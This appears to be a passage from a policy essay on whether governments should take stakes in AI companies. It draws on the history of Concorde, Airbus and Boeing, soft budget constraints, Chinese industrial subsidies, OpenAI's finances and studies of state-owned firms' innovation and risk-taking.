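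These cases are too few to establish a general law. The American programme was also at an earlier stage than Concorde when it ended, and had produced less for the money spent. But the comparison suggests considering whether anyone outside the government can refuse to pay more, as well as the size of the government's stake in an AI developer. If OpenAI donated 5% of its shares, Congress might never have to vote on money for the company and would lose that regular opportunity to object. It would regain the opportunity if the company later asked for public money.

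### How far AI resembles Concorde

Unlike Concorde, AI has many paying customers. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was $50 billion (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). An AI company and its owners can see every month whether customers are still paying, whereas Concorde's supporters had to rely on forecasts and on options that airlines could give up.

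A company with paying customers can still lose money. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, 20% less than the company had hoped for, and that it made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in a single quarter. It was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. If the US government owned part of a company in that position, it might have to choose between putting in public money and watching its stake lose value. Officials who had publicly praised the investment would find the second choice embarrassing, much as British and French leaders did in 1974.

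A government can give up a shareholding more easily than Britain or France could have left the Concorde treaty. It can sell its shares in a listed company, or let other investors finance the company, without another country suing for damages. AI development also has more points at which it can stop, because a company can cancel one training run and go on selling the models it already has, whereas Concorde was worth almost nothing until the whole aircraft worked. However, a government could lose these advantages by promising long-term funding or by sharing a project with allies under a treaty as strict as the 1962 one.

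The larger difference is the reason for stopping. Concorde's critics mainly wanted to end it because it lost money, but two governments carried on anyway. A dangerous AI model might be very profitable, and most of the people it could harm would not be its customers. A government that wanted to stop it would have to give up revenue instead of saving money, a choice that no sponsor of a supersonic airliner faced.

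## Does state backing end in retaliation or in agreement? Airbus and Boeing

European governments were still paying for Concorde when they began work on the airliner that led to Airbus, which now delivers more aircraft than Boeing. Airbus took sales from American manufacturers for decades, so its history shows how a government responds when a foreign champion starts to win. The United States and Europe agreed to limit their support for aircraft makers in 1992 and again in 2021. Between the agreements, they fought a 17-year legal dispute and put tariffs on each other's cheese, tobacco and spirits.

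### The consortium and its owners

In the mid-1960s several European manufacturers had designs for large airliners, but none would take the financial risk of building one. In 1967 Britain, France and West Germany agreed to study a wide-body aircraft for short routes, the A300. They wanted 75 orders by July 1968 but did not get them. Britain doubted that it would recover its money and left in April 1969, since no treaty bound it to stay as one had with Concorde. West Germany then offered to pay up to half the cost if France did the same, and France agreed.

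The Airbus Industrie consortium dates from December 1970. The French state company Aérospatiale owned half, and Deutsche Airbus, a joint venture of two West German manufacturers, owned the other half. Spain's largely state-owned CASA took 4.2% in 1971. Britain came back in 1979, when British Aerospace, then state-owned, bought 20%. That left the French and German partners with 37.9% each. Companies wholly or largely owned by governments now held about 62% of the consortium. Today Airbus is a single listed company, and the French, German and Spanish states together hold about a quarter of its shares.

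Early sales of the A300 were poor. Most of the first orders came from national airlines such as Air France and Lufthansa, and there were no new orders between December 1975 and May 1977. Some officials wanted to end the programme. Then the American airline Eastern leased four A300s as a trial, found that they burned 30% less fuel than its existing wide-body aircraft, and ordered 23. A private company might well have given up during those 17 months. The governments' patience looks wise in hindsight, but officials in 1976 could not have known that the A300, unlike Concorde, would find customers.

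### How launch aid works

Launch aid is a government loan for developing an aircraft. The manufacturer repays it from the aircraft's sales, whereas a bank would normally expect repayment even if the aircraft didn't sell.

Suppose an aircraft costs €6 billion to develop and is equally likely to sell 100 or 1,000 units. Each sale earns the company €10 million before development costs. The governments lend a third of the development cost, €2 billion. They get €4 million for each of the first 500 aircraft sold, enough to repay the loan, and a royalty of €1 million on each one after that. These figures are invented and leave out interest.

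| | 100 sold | 1,000 sold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company without launch aid | −€5 billion | +€4 billion | −€0.5 billion |
| Company with launch aid | −€3.4 billion | +€3.5 billion | +€0.05 billion |
| Governments | −€1.6 billion | +€0.5 billion | −€0.55 billion |

With launch aid, the company expects a small profit instead of a loss, because taxpayers bear much of the loss if the aircraft fails. It therefore builds an aircraft that it otherwise would not. The governments also gain a reason to want high sales, as shareholders would, even if they own none of the company.

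Governments sometimes lose money on this kind of backing. Germany lent more than €900 million for the A380, Airbus's double-deck airliner, and had recovered only about a third when Airbus announced in 2019 that it would end production.

### Who gained from Airbus

Airbus looks like a real-world case of the profit-shifting model, in which a subsidy moves profit from a foreign firm to a domestic one. Economists have tried to measure whether Airbus's subsidies worked.

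Richard Baldwin and Paul Krugman simulated competition between the A300 and the Boeing 767 in 1988. They found that airlines gained from lower prices and that the United States lost because Boeing earned less. It was unclear whether Europe gained overall, since the subsidies cost about as much as its travellers might have gained. In 1995, when Airbus had a wider range of aircraft, Damien Neven and Paul Seabright estimated that Europe would probably earn a positive return, largely at the expense of American manufacturers. Airlines gained less than one might expect, because without Airbus the weaker American company, McDonnell Douglas, would have given Boeing more competition.

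All of these results depend on a guess about what the industry would have looked like without Airbus. In 2004, Douglas Irwin and Nina Pavcnik studied the narrower question of how prices changed once governments limited their subsidies. They estimated that wide-body aircraft prices rose by about 3.7% after the 1992 agreement, which is the rise they would expect from a 5% increase in manufacturers' costs. So the limits seem to have had an effect, and airlines paid part of the cost through higher prices.

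### Political interference and safety approval

The think tank R Street uses Airbus as a warning against government stakes in AI companies. It concedes that Airbus built competitive aircraft but blames government ownership for "chronic interference in business and engineering decisions". Its main example is the A380, which ran into a production crisis in 2006 that put it more than two years behind schedule and, by R Street's figures, cost the parent company an initial $7 billion. The French president and the German chancellor then negotiated over which country's workers would lose their jobs, and the chief executive called the political interference "a poison".

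The criticism has some merit. Engineers in Hamburg and Toulouse had used different versions of the same design software, so the wiring did not fit when the sections came together. A company that had not divided its work between countries to satisfy their governments might have avoided this. But a long delay is weak evidence against state ownership, because Boeing, a private company, delivered its 787 more than three years late.

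In 2025 Airbus delivered 793 airliners and Boeing 600, which gave Airbus 57% of the two companies' total. Political interference clearly did not stop Airbus from competing, which is the obvious reply to R Street. But that share overstates Airbus's strength, because Boeing was still recovering from two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, and from the production problems that followed. Airbus had also loosened its political ties in 2013 by ending a pact that had let a few French and German shareholders control its board.

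Aviation authorities, separate from the ministries that lent Airbus money, certified the safety of each new type of aircraft. The French and West German authorities, whose governments had a stake in the A300's success, approved it in 1974. But Airbus also needed approval from the Federal Aviation Administration before American airlines could fly the aircraft, and the United States had no reason to favour Airbus. A state-backed AI developer would face a similar check only if the countries where it sold its models ran their own tests on them.

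### From the 1992 agreement to the tariffs

In 1992 the United States and the European Community agreed that direct government support could cover no more than a third of the cost of developing a new airliner, and that the manufacturer had to repay it within 17 years. The agreement also banned new production subsidies and limited indirect support, such as military research that also helps a company build airliners, to 3% of the industry's annual commercial turnover. It therefore covered the kinds of support each side accused the other of giving.

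The limits lasted 12 years. *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce* (Rogelberg, 2026) recounts that by the early 2000s Airbus was delivering more aircraft than its American rivals. The United States had accepted some launch aid while Boeing was comfortably ahead. In October 2004 it withdrew from the agreement and brought a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The European Union brought its own case against the United States.

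The WTO eventually ruled against both. Launch aid had given Airbus finance on better terms than the market offered, while Boeing had benefited from federal research money and from tax breaks in Washington state. In 2019 the WTO authorised American tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods, Air Freight News reports, and a year later it allowed European tariffs on $4 billion of American goods.

Retaliation won some concessions. In 2020 Washington state ended a tax break for Boeing, at the company's own request, and Airbus agreed to change the terms of its French and Spanish loans for the A350. Neither concession satisfied the other side. The aircraft dispute also cost cheese makers and distillers money through retaliatory tariffs, which gave them a reason to lobby for a settlement.

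This history only partly supports the idea that when one state backs a national champion, a rival state gives its own companies more support. The American government funded aerospace research long before Airbus existed, so much of Boeing's help cannot have been a response to Airbus. When the United States did respond, it mostly used trade law and tariffs. It also defended Boeing throughout without owning shares in it, which fits the view that governments defend important companies whoever owns them.

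### The truce and the loan

The two sides suspended their tariffs for five years in June 2021, and the United States reached a similar understanding with Britain two days later. The Federal Register's *Suspension of Action* (2021) sets out what each side said it intended to do:

- It would finance its aircraft maker only on market terms, meaning terms that a private lender might offer.
- It would fund aircraft research through an open process and share the results of work that the government had fully paid for.
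- It would not give its own manufacturer research money in a way that harmed the other side.
- It would work with the other side against unfair practices by third parties.

The third party was mainly China, which is developing its own airliners. Both sides had come to worry more about Chinese competition than about each other, and Biden (2021), in *Statement by President Joseph R Biden Jr on Agreement*, promised that they would work together to challenge Chinese practices in the industry.

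The truce was due to expire in July 2026 but continued, though less formally than in 2021. The EU extended its tariff suspension without an end date. The European Commission's *Reglamento de Ejecución (UE) 2026/1549 de la Comisión* (2026) cites as a reason that the United States had not reimposed its tariffs, and says the Commission will keep the suspension under review. Washington announced no extension but left its tariffs off, and people familiar with the matter told Reuters that both sides had in effect set the dispute aside for now, according to Air Freight News' *Boeing asks US to intervene over record EU loan to Airbus*.

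A loan then put the truce in doubt. On 29 June, four days after the EU decided on the extension, its lending arm, the European Investment Bank, promised Airbus €3 billion for research and development. The bank's *EIB commits €3 billion to Airbus to boost Europe’s industrial base* (2026) calls the company a "European aerospace champion" and says the two had signed a contract for the first €1 billion. The loan was the bank's largest to a company. Boeing complained to the American government in July and asked for a full account of the terms. It also pointed out that the money would support investment up to 2030, the year Airbus plans to start developing a successor to its best-selling A320neo.

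Both sides say they want market terms, so the dispute is about whether this loan has them. The bank told Reuters that it was a normal, interest-bearing loan. Euronext's *European Investment Bank commits EU3 billion Airbus* quotes Airbus's finance chief praising its "highly competitive terms and extended flexibility". That could describe a subsidy, or just a good deal from a bank that can itself borrow cheaply. If the rate were one percentage point below what private lenders would charge, Airbus would save €30 million a year once it had borrowed the full €3 billion.

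Only someone who has seen the contract can judge the Airbus loan, and in late October the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, complained that his office had received no details. According to Naharnet's *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk* (2026), an EU spokesperson replied that the loan was "not launch aid for a specific new aircraft program" and promised to provide the necessary information. Greer warned that the loan might break the 2021 deal, and Rogelberg adds that it could also put the wider US-EU trade agreement at risk. Marc Busch, a trade specialist at Georgetown University, thought Europe would never back down, partly because Airbus provides 135,000 jobs there.

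Greer had already cited the loan in July, when the EU fined Google nearly $1 billion. USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* presents the loan and the fine as proof that Europe was targeting successful American companies. A dispute over one national champion can therefore affect how a government treats quite different companies, including AI developers.

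So far the Trump administration has threatened more than it has done. It investigated aircraft imports on national security grounds, and the president accepted the finding that they were a threat. But he ordered negotiations instead of tariffs, according to Thomson Reuters' *US Section 232 aircraft no immediate tariffs*, with a report due within 180 days of 9 July 2026, or by early January 2027.

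### Why agreement took so long

States can agree to limit support for their champions, but the history of Airbus and Boeing suggests that they do so slowly and only when each has something to lose. In the 1970s Europe had little reason to accept limits, because without subsidies it would have had no Airbus. By 1992 Airbus was established and could survive a cap on support. The first agreement came 22 years after Airbus was founded, and the second came 17 years after the first collapsed. AI companies can release several generations of models in a single year, so a deal that took two decades would be of little use.

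The United States and China both already have AI companies worth protecting, so in that respect they resemble the United States and Europe in 1992 more than in 1970. Their position is harder in other ways. The United States and Europe were military allies, their airlines bought each other's aircraft, and by 2021 both were worried about China. A cap on subsidies would also affect the two AI industries unequally, because American developers raise enormous sums from private investors, and an agreement modelled on the one from 1992 would not restrict that money.

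Both aircraft agreements limited government funding, but neither required Airbus or Boeing to build more slowly or test more carefully. Limits on state money might remove one source of pressure on AI developers to hurry, but they would not make a company delay a dangerous model.

Even a limit on government funding is hard to check if the other side keeps the terms private. The 2021 truce relied on each government to disclose what it was doing, and gave neither the right to inspect the other's contracts. Help for an AI developer could be even harder to detect, since a government can provide cheap electricity or time on a public supercomputer without making a loan.

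## Can state-backed firms go on spending at a loss?

A private company that loses money has to keep persuading investors to risk more, whereas a state-backed one may need to persuade only a minister. Airbus's early backers kept paying through 17 months without a new order, and the aircraft then found customers, but Concorde's backers were just as patient and lost their money. A state-backed AI developer could go on training larger models after its competitors had run out of cash. The competitors would then have to find similar backing or drop out.

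### The soft budget constraint

The Hungarian economist János Kornai noticed that loss-making state firms in socialist Hungary rarely closed. The authorities gave them subsidies, cut their taxes, lent them more or let them raise prices. A firm has a hard budget constraint if it must close when it can neither cover its costs nor borrow. Kornai called the constraint soft when the firm expects someone else to cover its losses. State ownership often creates that expectation, but a private bank that is too large to close can have it too.

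Expecting a rescue changes a firm's behaviour before any rescue happens. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) states Kornai's point as a rule that producers make less effort when a rescue is more likely. Suppose failure would cost a firm's owners 100, and the firm can spend 8 to make failure 20 percentage points less likely. If nobody will rescue the firm, the spending saves the owners 20 on average, so they approve it. If they think there is a 70% chance that the government will cover the loss, the spending saves them only 6 on average, so they refuse it and the firm remains more likely to fail.

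### Why a careful lender finishes a bad project

In 1995 the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin explained why even a lender that cares only about money might create a soft budget constraint. Suppose a lender has spent 10 on a project and then learns that the project needs another 10 to finish and will return 12. The lender would have refused at the start if it had known this, because the whole project costs 20 and loses 8. But the first 10 is already spent. Paying another 10 to get 12 gains 2, so the lender loses 8 instead of 10.

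The lender correctly ignores what it has already spent, so this is not the sunk-cost error. The harm arises because borrowers can predict what the lender will do. Managers who gain pay and status from running a project will propose it even if they know it will need a second payment. They would not propose it if the lender could commit to stopping after the first. *Two-Instrument Screening under Soft Budget Constraints* (2025), which applies the theory to local government finance, describes how, in general, rescues that make sense afterwards weaken effort and encourage borrowing beforehand.

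Dewatripont and Maskin found that many small lenders can be tougher than one large one. A small lender that has run out of money needs a second lender to finish the project, who will want part of the return of 12. The first then has less reason to supervise the work closely. If poorer supervision cuts the return to 9, nobody will put in another 10, and managers know it. But small lenders will also abandon some good projects that take a long time to pay off. Unlike a small lender, a government can tax and borrow, so it can support a slow success like Airbus but struggles to make a believable threat to stop funding.

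Governments also gain from a project in ways a lender does not. Suppose finishing it would take another 10 and return only 7. The government values the jobs saved at 1.5 and the prestige at 1. Cancelling the project would also cut the company's market value by 20, and in one case the government owns a tenth of the shares.

| | Commercial lender | State without shares | State with a 10% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
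| Return from finishing | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Jobs | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Prestige | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss avoided on shares | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total, against a cost of 10 | 7, so stops | 9.5, so stops | 11.5, so pays |

With these invented numbers, the stake is enough to make the government pay, but only because jobs and prestige had already brought it close. A private investor with a tenth of the company would save the same 2 on its shares. AI developers already have several investors with large holdings.

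Some public support limits the loss in advance. With launch aid, for example, a government decides before work on an aircraft begins how much it will lend, although the manufacturer can ask for more later.

### Chinese shipbuilding

China made shipbuilding a strategic industry in 2006. Much of the state support that followed was hard to see from outside, so economists have had to infer it. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes how Myrto Kalouptsidi did this in a 2018 study. Kalouptsidi estimated shipyards' production costs, found that Chinese costs had changed after 2006, and attributed the change to subsidies. Kalouptsidi then used a model of the world market to simulate what would have happened without the subsidies.

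In that model, without the subsidies, China's industry would have been half as large and ships would have cost more. Shipping companies therefore gained from the subsidies, but Japanese shipyards lost orders to Chinese yards with higher real costs. If Chinese yards became more efficient after 2006 for some other reason, the method could count part of that improvement as a subsidy.

Kalouptsidi later worked with Panle Jia Barwick and Nahim Bin Zahur on a fuller study, *China's Industrial Policy* (2019). They used data on shipyards around the world to model yards' decisions to open, expand, build and close. They estimated that China's support between 2006 and 2013 came to more than 500 billion yuan (over $75 billion). By their estimate, it more than doubled both investment and the number of new yards, and raised China's share of the world market by over 40%. Most of the extra output came at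 the expense of yards in other countries.

The financial return was poor, with each yuan of support adding only about 0.18 yuan to the lifetime profits of Chinese shipyards. Support for new yards was especially wasteful because it attracted many small, inefficient firms that later stood idle. A commercial investor would have stopped much earlier, but a government that mainly wanted market share could still call the policy a success, which should worry competitors.

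### Solar panels and electric cars

Solar manufacturing shows that a state can keep an industry going while letting some of its firms fail. Suntech, a Chinese company that was once the world's largest panel maker, lost $1 billion in 2011 and went bankrupt in 2013. LDK Solar's home city of Xinyu agreed in 2012 to repay one of the company's loans with public money, but LDK's Chinese subsidiaries still went bankrupt in 2015. Other Chinese manufacturers expanded, and China now makes more than 80% of the world's panels.

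Foreign manufacturers did badly in the same years. South Korea's Hanwha Group bought Germany's Q-Cells out of bankruptcy in 2012, and Centrosolar, another German company, went bankrupt in 2014. Germany had subsidised solar power generously, but the subsidies went to people who installed panels, wherever the panels were made.

Government backing can delay a company's failure without preventing it, as happened with the American solar company Solyndra. In 2009 the Obama administration guaranteed $535 million of its loans. In early 2011, when the company was short of cash, officials eased the loan terms so that private investors would put in more, as Dewatripont and Maskin would predict. Solyndra still filed for bankruptcy that September. The government did not refinance it a second time, partly because cheap conventional panels had made its unusual design uncompetitive.

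In China, success led to a glut. Local governments had each supported factories that brought them jobs and tax revenue, and none had to deal with the national oversupply. Prices fell until even the largest solar manufacturers were losing billions of yuan, and carmakers fought a price war too. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Politburo warned against "involution", the Chinese term for competition so intense that everyone works harder without gaining.

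Beijing has since tried to limit the damage. It cut the tax rebate on solar exports in December 2024 and ended it in April 2026. In June 2025 large carmakers promised to pay their suppliers within 60 days, after years of using late payment as a cheap source of credit. An amended competition law, in force since October 2025, bars online platforms from making merchants sell below cost. The central government is in effect trying to restore financial discipline that local governments had weakened. The campaign has taken more than two years, which suggests how hard this is once thousands of jobs depend on firms that run at a loss.

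Subsidies can also do much better than they did in shipbuilding. *Heterogeneous Diffusion of Electric Vehicles in China* (2026) estimates that each yuan of electric car subsidy created 3.38 yuan of total surplus, the combined gain to buyers and producers. Producers received 76% of the private gain. But the study calculates producers' gain by multiplying the number of cars sold by the markup on each one. This leaves out fixed costs such as factories and research, so a carmaker could contribute to the surplus and still lose money every year. The estimate is not directly comparable with the 0.18 for shipbuilding, which counts only domestic profits.

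### Losses without a state owner

The leading AI developers have run large losses without a government to cover them. OpenAI's operating loss grew from $8.8 billion in 2024 to $20.9 billion in 2025. In one quarter of 2026 it lost $13.5 billion, almost two-thirds of its loss for all of 2025. In late 2025 it had commitments to spend about $1.4 trillion on data centres over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. That average is three and a half times the $50 billion in annualised revenue it had reached by late 2026. OpenAI and its partners have since scaled back some of the plans. In 2025, OpenAI forecast that it would spend more cash than it took in until 2029.

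Investors have accepted these losses because they expect large profits later. This is not a soft budget constraint, because investors can refuse to pay if they change their minds. But some of OpenAI's investors have another reason to keep paying. In the February 2026 funding round, Amazon put in $50 billion and Nvidia $30 billion. Amazon rents out computing power and Nvidia sells chips, so both can earn back part of their investment when OpenAI spends it.

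Grogan argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) that this arrangement removes the discipline investors normally provide. An ordinary investor presses a company to spend less on computing, but an investor that also sells the computing gains when the company spends more. Nvidia went further in August 2026, when it agreed to provide a $105 billion backstop for OpenAI's lease of a data centre in Ohio. A supplier with that much at stake resembles the government in the table, except that its motive is its own sales rather than jobs and prestige.

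Grogan overstates the case by treating the valuations as largely a product of these circular deals. Singapore's state funds and the public investors in Anthropic's November 2026 stock offering all bought into the company without selling it chips. Such investors can also lose patience. Anthropic's shares fell within days of the listing, as a wider sell-off took the S&P 500 share index 10% below its peak, and OpenAI has postponed its own listing until 2027.

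### The dispute over a backstop

OpenAI's critics think the company has already looked to the government to loosen its budget. In November 2025 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that federal loan guarantees could help finance AI infrastructure. Lenders accept a lower interest rate on a guaranteed loan because the government promises to repay them if the borrower can't. On $100 billion of debt, a rate one percentage point lower would save the borrower $1 billion a year. The government would pay nothing unless the borrower defaulted, which makes a guarantee look cheaper than it is.

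The suggestion drew immediate criticism, and Friar withdrew it. In a statement that Grogan quotes, Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted such guarantees for its data centres, and that companies should not expect taxpayers to rescue them from bad decisions. He said the company had discussed guarantees only for chip factories in the United States. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout for AI. He pointed out that the country had at least five major companies building frontier models, so if one failed, others would take its place.

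Grogan reads the episode as a sign of financial weakness because Altman had to disavow guarantees while still lobbying for policies that would help OpenAI build. That may be right, but financially healthy companies also want cheap loans.

Sacks gave a reason to believe his refusal. A government can let one company fail more easily if four others can serve its customers. That reason is weaker if all five get into trouble together, which could happen because they share many of the same suppliers, lenders and investors. He also spoke before any company needed help. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, the lender sincerely intends to refuse at the start but changes its mind once refusing becomes the more expensive choice.

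In August 2026 Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, said it was important to assess whether the AI industry was becoming too big to fail. American technology companies were on course to spend an estimated $650 billion on AI data centres that year. An economist at the bank HSBC said in November that little could prevent a global recession if the boom collapsed. Officials who believe that would have a strong reason to support AI companies, whether or not the government owned a stake in them.

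### What a stake would add

The 5% stake that OpenAI has offered would not directly help it keep spending at a loss, because the company would donate the shares and receive no cash. If the government bought new shares instead, OpenAI would receive money, but the $42.6 billion at which the stake was valued would cover only about three fiscal quarters of losses at the recent rate. Any larger effect would have to come from lenders and investors who provided more money because they expected the government to protect its holding.

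While markets are healthy, that expectation should add little. Microsoft owns about 23% of OpenAI, worth nearly $200 billion at the same valuation, so it would lose more than four times as much as the government if the company failed. If $20 billion were enough to save OpenAI, either would gain by paying it, but Microsoft would gain far more. Nvidia would also have a reason to pay, to protect its backstop and its sales. Each would prefer that somebody else paid, and they might find it easy to ask a government that owned shares. Still, private investors have the stronger reason to act as long as they have the money.

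In a severe downturn, OpenAI's private backers might not have the money to support it. A fall in AI shares that left OpenAI desperate for cash would also hurt Nvidia, Microsoft and the lenders behind the data centres, while the US government could probably still borrow. The government might then rescue the industry to prevent a recession, as it rescued carmakers after 2008 without having owned any of their shares. A government stake would matter most in deciding which companies to save. If the government could save only two of five developers, officials would find it hard to leave out the one whose shares they had put into a public fund or children's savings accounts.

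The ban on bailouts in Senator Sanders's bill would apply only to the fund's own money, so Congress could still vote to rescue a company with Treasury money. The pressure to do so would be much greater than with a 5% stake, because the public would own half of each company and annual payments to citizens would depend on its value. Chinese funds have taken the opposite approach, and some write a tolerance for losses into their rules.

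A company can also expect help after it has harmed other people, which can make it careless. Economists call this charity hazard, as when people buy less insurance because they expect relief after a disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives two conditions for charity hazard in frontier AI. A catastrophe must be large enough to trigger an emergency response, and people must think the industry is so important to the economy or national security that the government would prop it up. State ownership doesn't affect the first condition but could make the second more likely to be met. The paper adds that a bailout is less likely if the public reacts to an accident by demanding strict regulation, as it did after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A government that owned shares in the company responsible would have more to lose from that reaction.

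Insurance could shift some of the cost back to the companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says the government is in practice society's insurer of last resort, and argues that a sound insurance system would make AI companies bear the cost of harms that now falls on taxpayers. American nuclear operators already have to share the cost of a major accident at any one of their plants. A similar scheme for AI would give each developer a reason to care about its competitors' safety tests. It would work best if companies had to pay into it before an accident, because a developer losing billions every quarter might have no money left afterwards.

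A softer budget has one possible advantage for safety. A company that is running out of cash has a strong reason to release a model early, because it needs the revenue, while a company with secure funding can wait. Whether it would wait depends on its goals. The Chinese shipyards used their subsidies to expand, and a developer racing for the lead might spend public money on a larger training run instead of three more months of tests.

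The government would have its best chance to insist on the tests during a rescue. In 2009 it made the chief executive of General Motors resign before it would give the company more help. An AI developer that had run out of other investors could not refuse the government votes, board seats or a veto over releases, though in a good year it could offer 5% of its shares without any of these. But officials would have to negotiate those terms during a financial crisis, when they would also want the company to start earning money as soon as possible.

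## Do state-owned firms innovate faster or slower?

Several studies find that state-controlled firms produce fewer patents for the money they receive than private firms do, and take fewer financial risks. If AI follows the same pattern, a state-controlled developer would fall behind its private competitors, even if public money kept it in business. Its models would not necessarily be safer. Power plants, hospitals and waterworks offer better evidence on safety than patents or financial risk-taking do, because regulators count their violations.

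### Why plain comparisons mislead

Governments don't choose at random which firms to own. They rescue some to save jobs, keep others because they are profitable or strategic, and sell the rest. Suppose a government owns ten firms, and five of them file ten patents a year and the other five file two, whoever owns them. If the government sells the five inventive firms, a researcher who compares private and state-owned firms a year later will find that the private ones file five times as many patents, even though the sale didn't affect how many patents any firm filed.

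In the early 1990s, the Czech government also sold its more profitable firms first. *Priorities and sequencing in privatization* (Gupta, Ham and Svejnar, 2008) studied 1,121 manufacturing firms sold in two waves. The 664 firms in the first wave had made an average profit of 47 million crowns in 1992, before their new owners took over, compared with 24.5 million for the 457 in the second. The government was distributing shares to citizens through voucher books that carried the prime minister's signature, and valuable shares won it goodwill. If it had cared mainly about efficiency, it would have started with the worst firms, which had the most to gain. Because the firms sold first were already more profitable, studies that treat the order of sale as random are likely to exaggerate the benefits of privatisation.

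A simple comparison of state-owned and privatised firms can be biased in either direction by which firms the state keeps. Du and Liu (2015), in *Selection, staging and sequencing in the recent Chinese privatization*, followed 49,456 wholly state-owned Chinese firms from 1998 to 2008 and identified 9,359 privatisations. The best and the worst firms were more likely to stay in state hands than those in the middle. Keeping the best firms makes state ownership look good, while keeping the worst makes it look bad. US government stakes in AI developers would raise the same problem. If only companies that wanted federal contracts offered shares, their later behaviour would partly reflect what they were like before the government invested.

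### Patents before and after a sale

Researchers can reduce this problem by following the same firms through a sale and comparing how they change with how similar firms that the state kept change. If patents rise from 10 to 14 a year in the privatised firms and from 10 to 11 in the state-owned ones, the estimated effect of privatisation is 3 extra patents a year. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes permanent differences between the groups and any trend they share. It does not correct for the government choosing to sell firms that were about to improve anyway.

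In *Intellectual Property Rights Protection, Ownership, and Innovation* (2017), Lily Fang, Josh Lerner and Chaopeng Wu found that Chinese state firms innovated more after privatisation, and that the increase was larger in cities that protected intellectual property well. Selection alone would not easily explain the difference between cities, since officials would have had to be better at picking promising firms to privatise where protection was strong. The difference also fits the theory of Hart and colleagues that public managers have little reason to develop good ideas.

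*From "Made in China" to "Innovated in China"* (2017), by Shang-Jin Wei, Zhuan Xie and Xiaobo Zhang, found that China's state-owned firms received more subsidies but its private firms had the better record of innovation. This finding is more exposed to selection bias because it compares different firms. Some of the subsidies may also have been meant to protect jobs, in which case patents per yuan is an unfair test. Patents are an especially rough measure of innovation in AI, where companies keep many of their best methods secret.

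Contrary to the usual explanation, Filippo Belloc argues in *Innovation in State-Owned Enterprises* (2014) that state firms' poor record on innovation comes from political interference and weak management, which a government could correct without selling the firm. He may be right, but a government that stopped interfering would also give up its main way to slow an AI developer down.

### Minority stakes and financial risk

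All of this concerns state-controlled firms. OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake would leave its present managers in charge, so studies of minority stakes are more relevant. In *Leviathan as a Minority Shareholder* (2013), Carlos Inoue, Sergio Lazzarini and Aldo Musacchio examined listed Brazilian firms in which the national development bank held minority stakes. The stakes raised the firms' return on assets, and firms that had good opportunities but were short of money invested more. These benefits shrank as local institutions developed. Frontier developers can already raise tens of billions of dollars privately, so they would probably gain less from a patient public shareholder than the Brazilian firms did.

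In *The role of state and foreign owners in corporate risk-taking* (2013), Narjess Boubakri, Jean-Claude Cosset and Walid Saffar studied 381 privatised firms in 57 countries and found that the more of a firm the state still owned, the less financial risk the firm took, as measured by how much its earnings varied. But earnings can also be steady because a state-backed monopoly has reliable customers or because subsidies cover a bad year. Governments also decide how much of each firm to keep, and Du and Liu found that those in China kept larger stakes in the best and worst performers.

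Evidence from American banks points the other way. During the financial crisis, the US Treasury invested $205 billion in banks, mostly in return for preferred shares, which normally carry no votes. *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2012) compared banks the government approved with similar applicants it rejected. The approved banks' capital, which absorbs losses, rose by 13.6% as a share of assets relative to the rejected banks. But they also moved into riskier mortgages, corporate loans and securities, and their default risk rose by 21.4% relative to the rejected banks.

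Most of the change happened within the same asset class, so it did not show up in the capital ratio. A bank that replaces a safe mortgage with a risky one of the same size can report the same ratio as before. An AI developer could similarly improve its score on the tests officials watch while taking more risk in areas they do not measure.

The government may have approved banks that were already heading for trouble. To allow for this, Duchin and Sosyura used banks' local connections to politicians on the House finance committees. These connections made approval more likely but should not otherwise have changed how much risk a bank took. The result held, although well-connected banks may have expected help whether or not they applied.

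Some banks won approval but never took the money, and their risk rose by a similar amount. Banks that repaid the Treasury did not become noticeably more careful. The government's shares therefore probably did not cause the change. Duchin and Sosyura think approval more likely signalled which banks the government would protect in future, which is how a soft budget constraint works.

The size of the bank may matter too. *The Effect of TARP on Bank Risk-Taking* (Black and Hazelwood) analysed 187,761 business loans from 81 banks. After the government invested, new loans became riskier at large recipients and less risky at small ones, compared with banks of similar size that received nothing. The large banks took more risk without lending more, which suggests they were relying on government protection. However, officials were also pressing banks to lend in a recession, and the sample included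 only seven small recipients. Frontier developers are more like the large banks, since officials are already asking whether the AI industry is becoming too big to fail.

The two sets of findings are compatible because a state must control a firm to restrain its managers, but it can lead them to expect a rescue without controlling the firm.

### Financial caution and safety

A risky loan mainly threatens the people who financed the bank, but an unsafe power plant or AI model can also harm people who have no connection with the company. An owner may guard against financial losses while neglecting harm to outsiders.

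*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared how often public and private facilities broke American environmental rules. It covered about 4,100 power plants and hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013.

| Type of violation | Difference at public facilities |
|---|---|
| Air pollution rules, any violation | about 9% more likely |
| Air pollution rules, high-priority violation | about 20% more likely |
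| Drinking water, health violations | 14% more |
| Drinking water, monitoring violations | 29% more |

The last row is probably the most revealing, because monitoring violations happen when a utility's staff fail to take samples, analyse them properly or report the results, whereas a poor water source can cause it to break a health limit. Konisky and Teodoro argue that violations hurt public agencies less because they face less immediate competition for capital and customers. These results therefore apply better to a government department than to a part-owned AI company, which would still compete for both.

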